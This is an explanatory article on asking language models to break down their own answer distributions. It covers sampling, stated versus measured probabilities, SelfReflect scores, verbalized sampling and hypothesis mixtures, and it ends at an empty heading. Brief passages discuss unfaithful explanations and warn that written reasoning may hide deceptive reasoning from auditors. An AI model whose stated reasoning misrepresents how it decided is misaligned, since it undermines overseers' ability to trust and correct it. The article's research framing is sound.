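# Asking a language model to break down its own predictions

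## What is being broken down, and into what

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Each reply is one of many the model could have given, and asking the same question again may produce a different one. Researchers try to break that whole set of possible replies into parts a person can read by asking the same model further questions. The parts might be a list of possible answers with their probabilities, or a list of considerations that pushed the answer one way. A breakdown obtained this way is a self-decomposition. Researchers still disagree about whether such breakdowns describe how the model reached its prediction or only give a readable account that fits the same output.

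### How one question comes to have many answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function with the name softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_T(t) = \frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the person running the model can usually choose. The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text, and has the model compute probabilities for the next position. This repeats until the software picks a token that ends the reply. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it.

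In a fictional example, a visitor tells a model that a museum is in a busy tourist district and that the schools are on holiday, then asks whether the museum will be open on Monday. Someone gives the model this same prompt 1,000 times, each time in a new conversation. The model answers yes 590 times and no 410 times. It therefore has an answer distribution, with 59% on yes, rather than a single answer.

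The replies behind that 59% differ in their wording. "Yes", "It should be open" and "Doors open at ten on Mondays" all count as yes. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, give the exact definition. A parser $\varphi$ maps each reply $y$ to the outcome it expresses, and the probability of an outcome $x$ is the sum over all replies that the parser maps to it:

$$\pi(x) = \sum_{y:\,\varphi(y)=x} P(y)$$

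Replies that contain no valid outcome go into a separate bin. The results also depend on the choice of parser. For example, one parser could count "Probably, but check the website" as a yes and another could count it as a third answer, which would change the 59%.

The chance of each reply also depends on the temperature, $T$. At $T=1$ the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens, while higher ones spread it more evenly. At $T=0$ the software always picks the most probable token. If the museum reply depended on a single token, with yes at 59% when $T=1$, then yes would rise to 67% at $T=0.5$ and fall to 55% at $T=2$, and every reply would be yes at $T=0$.

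The effect of temperature is harder to calculate in advance when a reply runs over many tokens, as most do. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) contains an experiment in which a model had to name the single best album. Across all its replies, the model named only two albums. It chose the favourite, *The Dark Side of the Moon*, in 90% of replies at temperature 0.8, 88% at 1.3 and 82% at 2.0. If the choice had depended on a single token, the favourite's share would have fallen from 90% to about 71% over the same range. In a companion experiment with an open question, the same album generally appeared around third or fourth place. Changing the form of the question therefore changed the favourite, while none of the temperature settings tested did.

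An answer distribution is specific to one exact prompt, and pooling over prompts can mislead badly. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, the economist Joshua Foster (2026) had models play a game in which each player picks one of two letters, and he varied which letter came first in the prompt. One version tested Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model that wrote out its reasoning before choosing, with payoffs that gave no reason to prefer either letter. In one of the two roles, the model picked the first-listed option in all 1,440 replies. Each option came first in half of the prompts, so the pooled share was 50%, as if the model had chosen at random, although its choice never varied for a given order. A museum figure of 59% averaged over many phrasings might likewise come from a model that always answers yes to some phrasings and always answers no to the rest.

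A count of replies also has sampling error. In Foster's experiments, the 95% margin of error near even odds was about nine percentage points with 120 replies and 4.5 with 480. With 120 replies, a result of 59% for the museum would barely exclude an even split.

The museum example is also more evenly balanced than many real cases. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, by giving it descriptions of survey respondents and having it answer opinion questions in their place, 50 times for each pairing of respondent and question. In 57% of the pairings, it gave the same answer all 50 times. The paper links this to post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In the OLMo-2 models, whose developers released a version from every training stage, the distance between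 the requested distribution and the one the model produced grew from 0.236 before post-training to 0.442 after it, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (a complete mismatch). The raw models were not good samplers either, but some of the certainty in an assistant's answer distribution seems to come from post-training, and a breakdown of that distribution will reflect it.

### Stated and measured probability

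When asked how likely the museum is to be open, the model might write "75%", which is a stated probability. A measured probability comes instead from counting the model's replies or from reading the probability of the answer's tokens directly from its output.

The stated number is itself a sample, so the "75%" for the museum could well be "60%" on the next attempt. When a model writes "95", it samples a 9 and then a 5, and other digits also had some probability at each position. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses this fact to build a finer-grained score.

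The two numbers may also measure different things, one being how likely the museum is to be open and the other how often the model would answer yes. A forecaster who thinks an event is 59% likely and must give a one-word answer will sensibly say yes every time. If a model did the same, its stated probability would be 59% and its measured probability 100%, and neither would be wrong.

That explanation doesn't apply when the model is told to randomize. Arabi and colleagues described a biased coin with a 0.005 probability of heads to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model put a probability of 0.678 on heads, although in the same set of experiments it could correctly identify the family and parameters of most of the distributions it failed to sample. Larger and newer models have the same problem. Foster told six of them to choose one of two letters with a given probability and the other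 letter otherwise. When the two probabilities were unequal, GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, while following the instruction exactly would have produced about 166. With access to an outside random number generator, it chose that letter 178 times, so it had evidently understood the instruction. Raising the temperature did not fix the problem in any of the three open-weight models he tested.

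In these experiments, the prompt supplied the target distribution. The results show that a model can write down a correct distribution while its answers follow another one, so a stated probability cannot be assumed to match the measured one. They do not show that a model's account of itself is wrong, because the models were not describing their own habits.

Measured probabilities have a weakness too, because a token's probability depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets and scored the same answers in different contexts. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the context reversed whether stated confidence or token probability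 was better calibrated, meaning closer on average to the share of answers that were right. This complicates the common view that stated confidence is less reliable than token probabilities, which is the conclusion of a review by Steyvers and Peters summarized in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026).

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) cautions that when a model writes out reasoning before it answers, the probabilities at the first token of its reply do not measure its final answer, because the reasoning comes in between. For these models, repeated sampling is the practical method.

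### Five ways to take 59% apart

Each part of a breakdown is a component. Five kinds of component recur in the research, and the museum's 59% would look different under each (all of the figures are fictional):

- Possible answers: the model lists "open all day" at 44%, "open in the afternoon only" at 15% and "closed" at 41%, and the first two make up the yes.
- Hypotheses: the model gives a 70% weight to the museum opening seven days a week, in which case it would answer yes 80% of the time, and a 30% weight to a regular Monday closure, in which case it would answer yes 10% of the time.
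- Factors: the model starts from 50%, adds 17 points for the tourist district, takes off 14 because the day is a Monday, and adds 6 for the school holidays.
- Reasoning steps: the model writes that many museums close on Mondays, that those in tourist districts often stay open, that holiday weeks bring visitors, and that this one is therefore probably open.
- Stated reasons: after answering, the model explains that the tourist district mattered most.

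The hypotheses form a mixture, a weighted average of simpler distributions:

$$p(y|x) = \sum_z p(z|x)\,p(y|x,z)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $z$ is a latent variable, meaning something the prompt leaves open. In this case, $z$ is the museum's weekly schedule. The sum is $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.59$. The factors also add up, but under a different rule. Reasoning steps and stated reasons usually come without numbers, so it may not be possible to add them.

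Some breakdowns stay close to ordinary prose. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) use the example of asking for the main city of France. A normal reply names Paris, and a more informative one gives it a probability of 75%. They want a reply that includes this probability and also mentions Toulouse and Marseille as the other candidates, so that one sentence covers everything the model might have answered.

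### Splitting answers and splitting activations

A separate line of research, also called decomposition, breaks down a model's internal numbers rather than its predictions. Some of these numbers are activations, the values that the model's artificial neurons take on as it processes text. In 2023 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, split the activations of a 512-neuron layer in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, each a pattern across many neurons. Single neurons had been hard to interpret. For example, one was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The features were more specific, with separate ones for DNA sequences and legal language, and a human evaluator who did not know which were features and which were neurons rated the features as much easier to interpret. Switching a feature on artificially changed the model's behaviour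 in predictable ways. Related methods split the weights, the fixed numbers that a model learns in training.

A method of this kind might find features for tourism or opening hours in the museum prompt, but it would take further work to explain how those features combine into 59%. Self-decomposition starts from the 59% and doesn't examine the network's internals. It therefore works on commercial models with private weights, and its output is readable from the start. The drawback is that all of its evidence is text from the system under examination, and nobody has checked that text by intervening inside the system.

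Since 2023, researchers have scaled feature methods to extract millions of features from production models. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) notes that people cannot interpret or use many of these features, and gives this as one reason to query models in plain language. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a hybrid method in which one network compresses a model's activations into a small set of concepts, and a second network receives only those concepts and a plain-language question about the model's behaviour. The question resembles a self-decomposition query, but the answer comes from a separate network and is based on the model's activations.

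### Three things a breakdown might claim

The weakest claim we can make for a breakdown is that it reproduces the output. The museum hypotheses do, since their weighted average is 59%. This is easy to check and fairly easy to achieve, because other weights would also have given 59%.

A stronger claim is that the breakdown predicts the output on other inputs. If the school holidays add 6 points, deleting them from the prompt should bring yes down to about 53%. An explanation can fit the original answer and still fail to predict the answer to a changed prompt. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers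 swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, although the principle that fully explained its first answer predicted that it would go straight again.

The strongest claim is that the breakdown describes the process that produced the output. Mayne and colleagues reason that a faithful explanation, one that matches what determined the answer, should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on similar inputs. Faithfulness tests often rest on that idea, but it is less safe to infer that an explanation is faithful because it helps with prediction. Suppose every tourist-district museum in the test prompts was also famous. A breakdown that attributed the output to the district would predict well even if the model had responded only to the famous name. The mistake would show only when someone asked about an obscure museum in a tourist district.

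The weaker claims are enough for some purposes. Foster recommends auditing how often a model makes each choice before anyone delegates decisions to it, which only requires counting its choices. Other uses require knowing how the model reached its answer. A doctor who consults a model about heart disease may want to know whether the patient's age determined the answer, because the doctor can check that against medical knowledge. A fluent explanation is no substitute for knowing this, and may do harm. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites a finding that longer explanations raise users' confidence in an answer whether or not it is accurate.

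Another motive is to find hidden influences on a prediction. Even classifiers that have to base their predictions on a fixed list of human-readable concepts can draw on information outside the list. The researcher De Santis told MIT News that such a model "might secretly use concepts we are unaware of". For a general-purpose assistant, nobody has drawn up a list. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own systems work. Auditors who plan to supervise models by reading their written reasoning face the same problem. Mayne and colleagues warn that if this reasoning is not what produced the decision, the auditors have only an illusion of transparency and can miss deceptive reasoning.

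## Listing the possible answers and their probabilities

The simplest breakdown of an answer distribution is a list of the answers the model might give, with a probability for each. For the museum question, the list was "open all day" at 44%, "open in the afternoon only" at 15% and "closed" at 41%. A list is the easiest breakdown to check, since anyone can ask the model the question many times and count the replies. Explaining why the answers differ requires hypotheses, which are a separate kind of breakdown.

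### Grouping replies by meaning

Nobody can write down all the answers to an open question in advance, so researchers often have a language model do the parser's job of sorting the replies. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, describe a method of this kind that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024. It groups sampled replies by meaning and then computes the entropy of the groups. The result, semantic entropy, measures how widely the replies spread:

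$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the share of replies in group $c$. The entropy is 0 when all replies fall into one group, and it grows as they spread more evenly over more groups. The museum replies give 0.98 bits when sorted into yes and no, but 1.46 bits when sorted into the three groups on the list, so two entropy figures are only comparable if the groupings are equally fine. Without any grouping, a model that gave the same answer in a hundred different wordings would look very uncertain.

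*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) used this method on sets of replies from several models and found between one and ten distinct answers per set. The smaller models' sets were spread almost evenly over that range, while about half of the sets from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash contained a single answer. Semantic entropy is a single number that measures how much the replies vary, so it doesn't show what the answers are.

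### What a perfect summary would contain

Kirchhof and colleagues want the model itself to write the list in ordinary prose. In their example, the reply names Paris and also mentions Toulouse and Marseille. To test whether models can do this, they first had to define a perfect summary.

Suppose someone draws $N$ replies to a question, $A^{(1)}$ to $A^{(N)}$, and obtains a summary $S$. They then ask the question once more and get a further reply, $B$. The summary is ideal if

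$$I\{A^{(1:N)};B\} = I\{S;B\}$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An ideal summary therefore carries as much information about the next reply as the whole pile of samples. Kirchhof and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to

$$p(B \mid A^{(1:N)}) = p(B \mid S)$$

so a reader who has only the summary would predict the next reply exactly as well as a reader who has all the samples. Statisticians call this property predictive sufficiency. If someone flips a coin 50 times, for example, the number of heads is sufficient for predicting the next flip, and the order of the flips adds nothing.

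Under this definition, "The capital of France is Paris" is a bad summary if the model sometimes answers Marseille. A summary is also bad if it mentions a period when Orléans was the capital but the model's replies never do, or if it lists the right cities with the wrong probabilities. The summary should match the model's replies even when they are false, so if a model wrongly answers Marseille in 80% of its replies, the ideal summary gives Marseille 80%. The definition doesn't limit length, so pasting in all the samples would satisfy it without helping anyone. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a summary's length alongside its score.

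### How the SelfReflect score works

Nobody can compute these probabilities over every possible reply. SelfReflect approximates the comparison with a fill-in-the-blank test:

1. The researchers draw 50 replies to a question from the model.
2. The same model writes a candidate summary of its possible answers.
3. The researchers draw a further reply and blank out one word of it.
4. A second language model, the judge, predicts the missing word twice. It sees the summary the first time and the 50 replies the second time.
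5. The score is the distance between the two predictions, so lower is better.

In one example, the question is who was the first prime minister of Australia. The summary gives Edmund Barton 70% and mentions Andrew Fisher and "Edmund Deakin" as alternatives. The further reply reads "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901." With the summary, the judge assigns 70% to Barton, 28% to Deakin and 1% to Fisher. With the 50 replies, it assigns 78% to Barton, 18% to Deakin and 1% to Fisher.

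The distance is the 1-Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one prediction into the other. It is about 0.10 here if any two different words are a distance of 1 apart. The researchers average this distance over all words except common ones such as "the", over 50 further replies to each question, and over 1,000 questions from each dataset. They flatten the judge's predictions first because the judge otherwise tends to put too much probability on a single word.

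Kirchhof and colleagues tested the score on pairs of summaries where they knew which one was better. A good summary scored higher than one with altered facts in 98.8% of pairs, and higher than one that only left out some possibilities and details in 93.2%. A language model that rated the summaries directly picked the better one in 47.3% of the harder pairs, which is no better than guessing. The score also agreed with the majority choice of human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with each other (0.69 against 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement).

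The SelfReflect score detects missing answers more reliably than missing probabilities. When one summary joined the possible answers with "or" and the other described their likelihoods in words, the second scored better in 73% of cases. This rose to 80% when the likelihoods were given as percentages.

### Twenty models and their own answers

The main experiment tested 20 open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 on questions from three factual question-answering datasets. The baseline was the greedy reply (the model's reply at temperature 0), which isn't meant to mention alternatives. The table gives seven of the models' scores, multiplied by 1,000.

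| Model | Questions where all replies agree | Greedy reply | Asked for a summary | Reasons first, then summarizes | Summarizes 20 of its own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7% | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Phi 4 14B | 36% | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | not reported | 96 | not tested | 105 | 90 |
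| Qwen3 32B (reasoning model) | not reported | 93 | not tested | 96 | 85 |

Asking for a summary improved on the greedy reply by one or two points in three of the smaller models. Everywhere else, the summaries matched the greedy reply or scored worse. Reasoning about the possibilities first usually lowered the score.

The greedy reply is a strong baseline because it is already the best possible summary when a model always gives the same answer. Any alternative the model adds in that case is one it would not have given. Samples from Qwen2.5 72B, the largest Qwen model in the test, agreed on one answer for 54% of the questions, but the model's reasoned summary still offered several answers for 67% of those. When the samples disagreed, the summary offered several answers 85% of the time. Kirchhof and colleagues describe whether the samples agree and whether the summary offers several answers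 as nearly independent, although the gap between 67% and 85% suggests a weak relationship.

The extra answers had some value, since the correct answer appeared in 74.1% of the reasoned summaries and 71.3% of the greedy replies. A longer list can therefore be more useful to someone looking for the correct answer even when it describes less accurately what the model would answer.

The models may have misunderstood the request, since a prompt that asks for all possible answers can be read as a question about the world rather than about the model's own habits. A fine-tuning experiment suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Kirchhof and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 10,000 good summaries, which showed the model exactly what they wanted. Its scores improved on the training questions but not on new ones, even from the same dataset, which suggests that it had memorized individual summaries.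 The experiment used one fairly small model, and none of the 20 models was among the large commercial models of 2026, so the result may not hold for those.

### Why reading the samples helps

The last column of the table shows the one method that worked. The researchers drew 20 replies from the model in separate conversations, pasted them into a new prompt and had the same model summarize them. For Qwen2.5 72B, this lowered the score from 91 to 84. On a subset of the questions, the model did slightly better (88) than people who summarized the same kind of samples (90). The method took about 4.5 seconds per question, compared with 1.6 for a greedy reply.

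Summarizing samples works because they already show how often the model gives each answer. If 15 of the 20 replies name Paris, the model only has to summarize the text it was given. Without the samples, it would have to estimate how often it would give each answer without first generating any. The request for a summary is also a new prompt with its own answer distribution, so the model's reply to it need not match its replies to the original prompt.

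The frequencies must come from the network in some form, because running it on the original question reproduces them. The experiment shows only that prompting and one kind of training failed to bring them into the summary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports related evidence from a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence it describes as "degenerate". The paper also tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's activations. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the main probe would rank the correct one higher about 80% of the time. The activations therefore held information about the model's reliability that its stated confidence did not convey. However, the probe predicted only correctness, and a full list of possible answers would require much more.

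The same pattern appears when models have to act on their uncertainty. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, the models could answer, ask for clarification or decline. When Qwen3-14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a set of their own sampled replies, they tended to answer directly if semantic entropy was low and to ask or decline if it was high. When they had only a prompt describing the options, their choices did not follow the entropy.

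In all these cases, the model drew its list from the samples it read. Another model could presumably have read the same 20 replies and written a similar list. A list made this way can describe the output accurately even if the model has no self-knowledge.

### Three readings of an output probability

A list can also look wrong because someone compares it with the wrong quantity. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, distinguish three distributions that a model's probabilities might represent. Their example is a biased coin that lands on heads more than half the time. Say that the true figure is 70%:

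- The completion distribution describes how text continues. If people write about heads more often than tails, regardless of the coin, a model that imitates text might put 80% on heads.
- The event distribution describes the world, so it puts 70% on heads.
- The response distribution describes the best answers to a question. The best single guess is always heads, so it puts 100% on heads.

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, randomly guessing heads in 70% of cases and tails in the rest is right only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$), compared with 70% for always guessing heads.

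Training affects which distribution to expect. A raw text predictor learns the first, which Wagner and Abend note can differ from the facts. Such models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention the colour of a yellow banana. Post-training rewards good answers, which pushes the model toward the response distribution. To get the event distribution, Wagner and Abend suggest asking the model to write out the probabilities, although the numbers may be wrong or may not sum to 100%.

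They argue that many published studies misread their results because they assume these distributions should be similar. If the museum opens on three Mondays in four, a stated probability of 75% is an excellent forecast but a poor description of the model's replies, 59% of which are yes. It would score well on a test of forecasting accuracy but poorly on SelfReflect.

### Stated answers and revealed beliefs

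One way to avoid the ambiguity is to compare what a model writes about probabilities with the probabilities it assigns to the next token in ordinary text. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues made this comparison for ten open-weight models in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*. They asked each model a multiple-choice question about a probability, such as the chance that two dice sum to 7. They also gave it an unfinished sentence about the same dice and read the probability of each possible next token. This distribution is sometimes called the model's revealed belief, as opposed to its stated belief.

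Their main case study concerns Sam, a hospital worker. The prompt gives the rates of three conditions, and 18% of the staff work in surgical wards:

| Condition | Surgical staff | Other staff | All staff, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout | 8% | 16% | 14.6% |
| Anxiety | 13% | 10% | 10.5% |
| Depression | 7% | 5% | 5.4% |

When asked to pick the probability that Sam suffers from anxiety, Llama 3.3 70B gave the correct option, 11%, a probability of 99.96%. The researchers then had it complete a sentence naming the condition Sam was most likely to suffer from. It gave anxiety a probability of 99.08%, although burnout is more likely. In the text that followed, the model correctly calculated the probabilities of all three conditions, including 14.56% for burnout, but then wrote that anxiety had the highest rate.

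The model's error was choosing the wrong condition, not putting 99% on a single one, since under Wagner and Abend's distinction a sentence about the most likely condition calls for a single best answer. The sentence also takes more calculation than the multiple-choice question, because it needs three weighted averages and a comparison between them instead of one average. The model had to name the condition before it could write out any of this calculation, which may explain part of the gap.

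That explanation works less well for dice. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a nearly even distribution for a single fair die, but when the prompt mentioned an earlier, unrelated roll, it shifted probability toward or away from the number rolled. The other models showed similar patterns. Even a model that correctly describes the rolls as independent can generate rolls that depend on earlier ones.

Earlier models also showed a gap between stated and measured confidence. In *Out of the (Black)Box*, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2025) had GPT-4 classify 10,000 news items about companies as positive or negative and state its confidence. It gave 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 for 85% of them. The stated confidence correlated only mildly with the token probabilities, and it was higher when the first answer GPT-4 sampled was positive. Still, each measure helped predict whether the classification was right, even when used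 alongside the other. The stated confidence therefore carried some information that the token probabilities did not, although GPT-4 is far behind current models.

### Lists that add variety

The best-known listing method, from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), has the different purpose of making replies more varied, because assistants tend to give the same few jokes or stories over and over. The prompt asks for five replies to a request, each with a probability.

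Zhang and colleagues trace the lack of variety to the people who rate replies during post-training. In 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct, the raters tended to find the more typical text more helpful. If a model learns from such ratings, its probabilities for equally good replies become

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

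Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the raw model, $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and $\beta$ is how strongly training keeps the model close to the raw one. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If the raw model gives two equally good jokes probabilities of 60% and 40%, the more likely one rises to 69% with $\gamma = 2$ and to 88% with $\gamma = 5$.

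When asked for one joke, a language model tends to give the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues argue that when asked for several jokes with their probabilities, it gives the most likely distribution of jokes, which can be close to the distribution the base model learned. In creative writing, this method made replies 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did.

Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with a probability for each, and the researchers averaged the lists from ten attempts. The averaged probabilities were close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12 (0 would be a perfect match). When the researchers asked only for a state, the model mostly answered California or Texas. The averaged list therefore resembled the training text, or the completion distribution in Wagner and Abend's terms, rather than the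 model's direct replies. This is expected, because the method is designed to produce more varied replies than asking directly. One version of the prompt asks for replies with probabilities below 10%, so the user's instructions partly determine the numbers.

It is also unclear how much the probabilities contribute to the variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions to compare verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers. After 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request had covered 92.8% of the possible answers and verbalized sampling 87.2%. With the small Llama 8B, verbalized sampling did slightly better, covering 93.8% against 92.4%.

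Jang and colleagues found a case where a list is useful because it differs from the samples. In survey experiments with GPT-4o, they had the model answer as 100 different Americans and counted the results. They also asked it once for the whole distribution of answers. The distribution it described was closer to the real survey results, with a distance of 0.22 compared with 0.46 for the counted answers, where 0 is a perfect match. Because the description differed from the counted answers, it was a poor predictor of what GPT-4o would say when answering as one of those respondents.

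### Lists that improve accuracy

Other researchers use lists to get better confidence estimates. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, prompt a model to consider every possible answer and give each a confidence, with the confidences adding up to 1. For open questions, they add "None of the above" to cover any answers the model has not listed. The idea is that a model that has to divide its confidence among several answers will be less likely to put 95% on its first guess.

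The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 scored 0.263 when asked for one answer and one confidence, and the method lowered this to 0.163. The share of correct answers hardly changed.

Much of this can be achieved with simple arithmetic. When Wang and colleagues dropped the instruction that the numbers must sum to 1, GPT-4.1's score was 0.236. Dividing those same numbers by their total brought it to 0.159, slightly better than when the model made them sum to 1 itself. This rescaling requires no knowledge of how the model would answer. It worked less well on open questions, where the model's own adjustment was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both methods are scored against the correct answer, so a model could get an excellent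 Brier score with a list that looks nothing like its own samples.

Training can strengthen the effect. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to write several answers with confidences in one reply. For one patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, the model listed tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. The reward for a list of $K$ answers $a_i$ with confidences $q_i$ was

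$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \in \mathcal{Y}^*] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(q_i - \mathbf{1}[a_i \in \mathcal{Y}^*]\right)^2$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^*$ is the set of correct answers and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards correct answers, and the second is a Brier score that penalizes badly chosen confidences.

When a model was trained to list diagnoses without confidences, its score for correct diagnoses per list was 0.79. Three separate replies from a model trained to give single answers scored 0.62 and used almost twice as many tokens. But the first diagnosis on the list was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a single answer. On programming tasks, however, the first answer also improved.

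The confidences were well calibrated for the medical questions but not for a set of trivia questions from which the researchers had removed some of the necessary information. The correct answer was on the list for fewer than 30% of these trivia questions, so the confidences should usually have added up to far less than 100%. But the model strongly tended to make them add up to 100%, which left almost no probability that all three answers were wrong.

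The reward used by Puri and colleagues encourages the model to find more correct answers, including ones that it would rarely give when asked for only one. In the medical results, which fit this reading, ten lists of three contained about eight different diagnoses on average, while 30 replies from the single-answer model contained about four. Puri and colleagues suggest that this approach could let models explore their "full internal distribution", but the reward never compares a list with the model's samples.

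### Training the samples to match the list

A list and a set of samples can also come to agree because someone changes the samples. Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the small model that put 0.678 on heads when the prompt called for 0.005. The model answers the same prompt many times, and reply $i$, with outcome $x_i$, earns the reward

$$A_i = 2\left(q(x_i) - \hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\right)$$

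where $q(x_i)$ is the probability that the prompt asks for and $\hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)$ is the share of the other replies with the same outcome. If 60% of the other replies are heads and the target is 0.5%, another heads earns −1.19 and a tails earns +1.19. Training therefore makes the model produce less of what it already produces too often. After one to three hours on a graphics processor, the probability of heads had fallen to 0.041, still about eight times the target but much closer. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports similar improvements in 12 models, sometimes at the cost of weaker arithmetic.

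In both papers, the prompt supplies the distribution and the model learns to follow it. To describe the museum replies, a model would instead have to learn to state how often it already gives each one. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried a modest version of this by training Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on ten of its own samples. The experiment failed its preregistered test. For 85% of the questions, the ten samples were either all correct or all wrong, and nearly all the training examples had a high target confidence. The model's best strategy was to write 95% for every question. The paper also reports a later attempt that partly succeeded, but this is weaker evidence because it came after the planned test had failed.

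## Splitting a prediction over hypotheses

A list of answers shows how often a model answers that the museum will be open, but not why its replies differ. One possible reason is that the prompt omits a relevant fact. The visitor never mentioned the museum's weekly schedule, so the 59% might be an average of a near-certain yes for a museum that opens daily and a near-certain no for one that closes on Mondays. Splitting the prediction over hypotheses means listing these possibilities, weighting each one, and finding out how the model would answer if that possibility were true.

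### From the formula to the queries

The mixture formula, $p(y|x) = \sum_z p(z|x)\,p(y|x,z)$, combines these numbers. The weight $p(z|x)$ is the probability of hypothesis $z$ given only the prompt, and $p(y|x,z)$ is the probability of answer $y$ if $z$ is true. The hypotheses must be mutually exclusive (no two can both be true) and exhaustive (at least one must be true). If a model listed "closes on Mondays" and "closes at least one day a week" as separate hypotheses about a museum, it would count the possibility of a Monday closure twice.

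The formula translates into four steps:

1. Ask the model for hypotheses about whatever the prompt leaves open, exactly one of which must be true.
2. Get a weight for each. The model can state the weights, or someone can ask it many times which hypothesis is true and count the replies.
3. Add each hypothesis to the original prompt in a new conversation, ask the original question again, and measure the answers over repeated samples.
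4. Multiply each measured probability by the weight of its hypothesis and add up the products.

For the museum, the result might look like this:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Probability of "open" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes on Mondays | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Opens daily | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.59 |

In this example, most of the uncertainty is about the schedule. Learning which schedule is correct would reduce the entropy of the replies from 0.98 bits to 0.29 bits, whichever schedule it is. Looking up the opening hours would therefore remove about 70% of the uncertainty.

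The weights on the hypotheses are often stated probabilities, while the probabilities of the answers under each hypothesis are measured. A model's stated and measured probabilities can differ widely, so a split that multiplies them may not describe any single distribution.

The formula can never be wrong because, as Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) point out in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, any answer distribution fits it trivially with a single hypothesis that has all the weight. Whether a split explains anything depends on what the hypotheses are about and how the numbers were obtained.

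The hypotheses could be about at least three things. One is the meaning of the question, because "open on Monday" could refer to next Monday or to Mondays in general. Another is the state of the world, such as the museum's schedule. A third is the kind of author or character whose text the model is predicting, since "yes" is more likely in a tourist brochure than from a cautious receptionist. The visitor can clarify the meaning by rephrasing the question and check the schedule on the museum's website. Neither would identify the author or character, which is a fact about the text rather than the museum.

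### Readings of an ambiguous question

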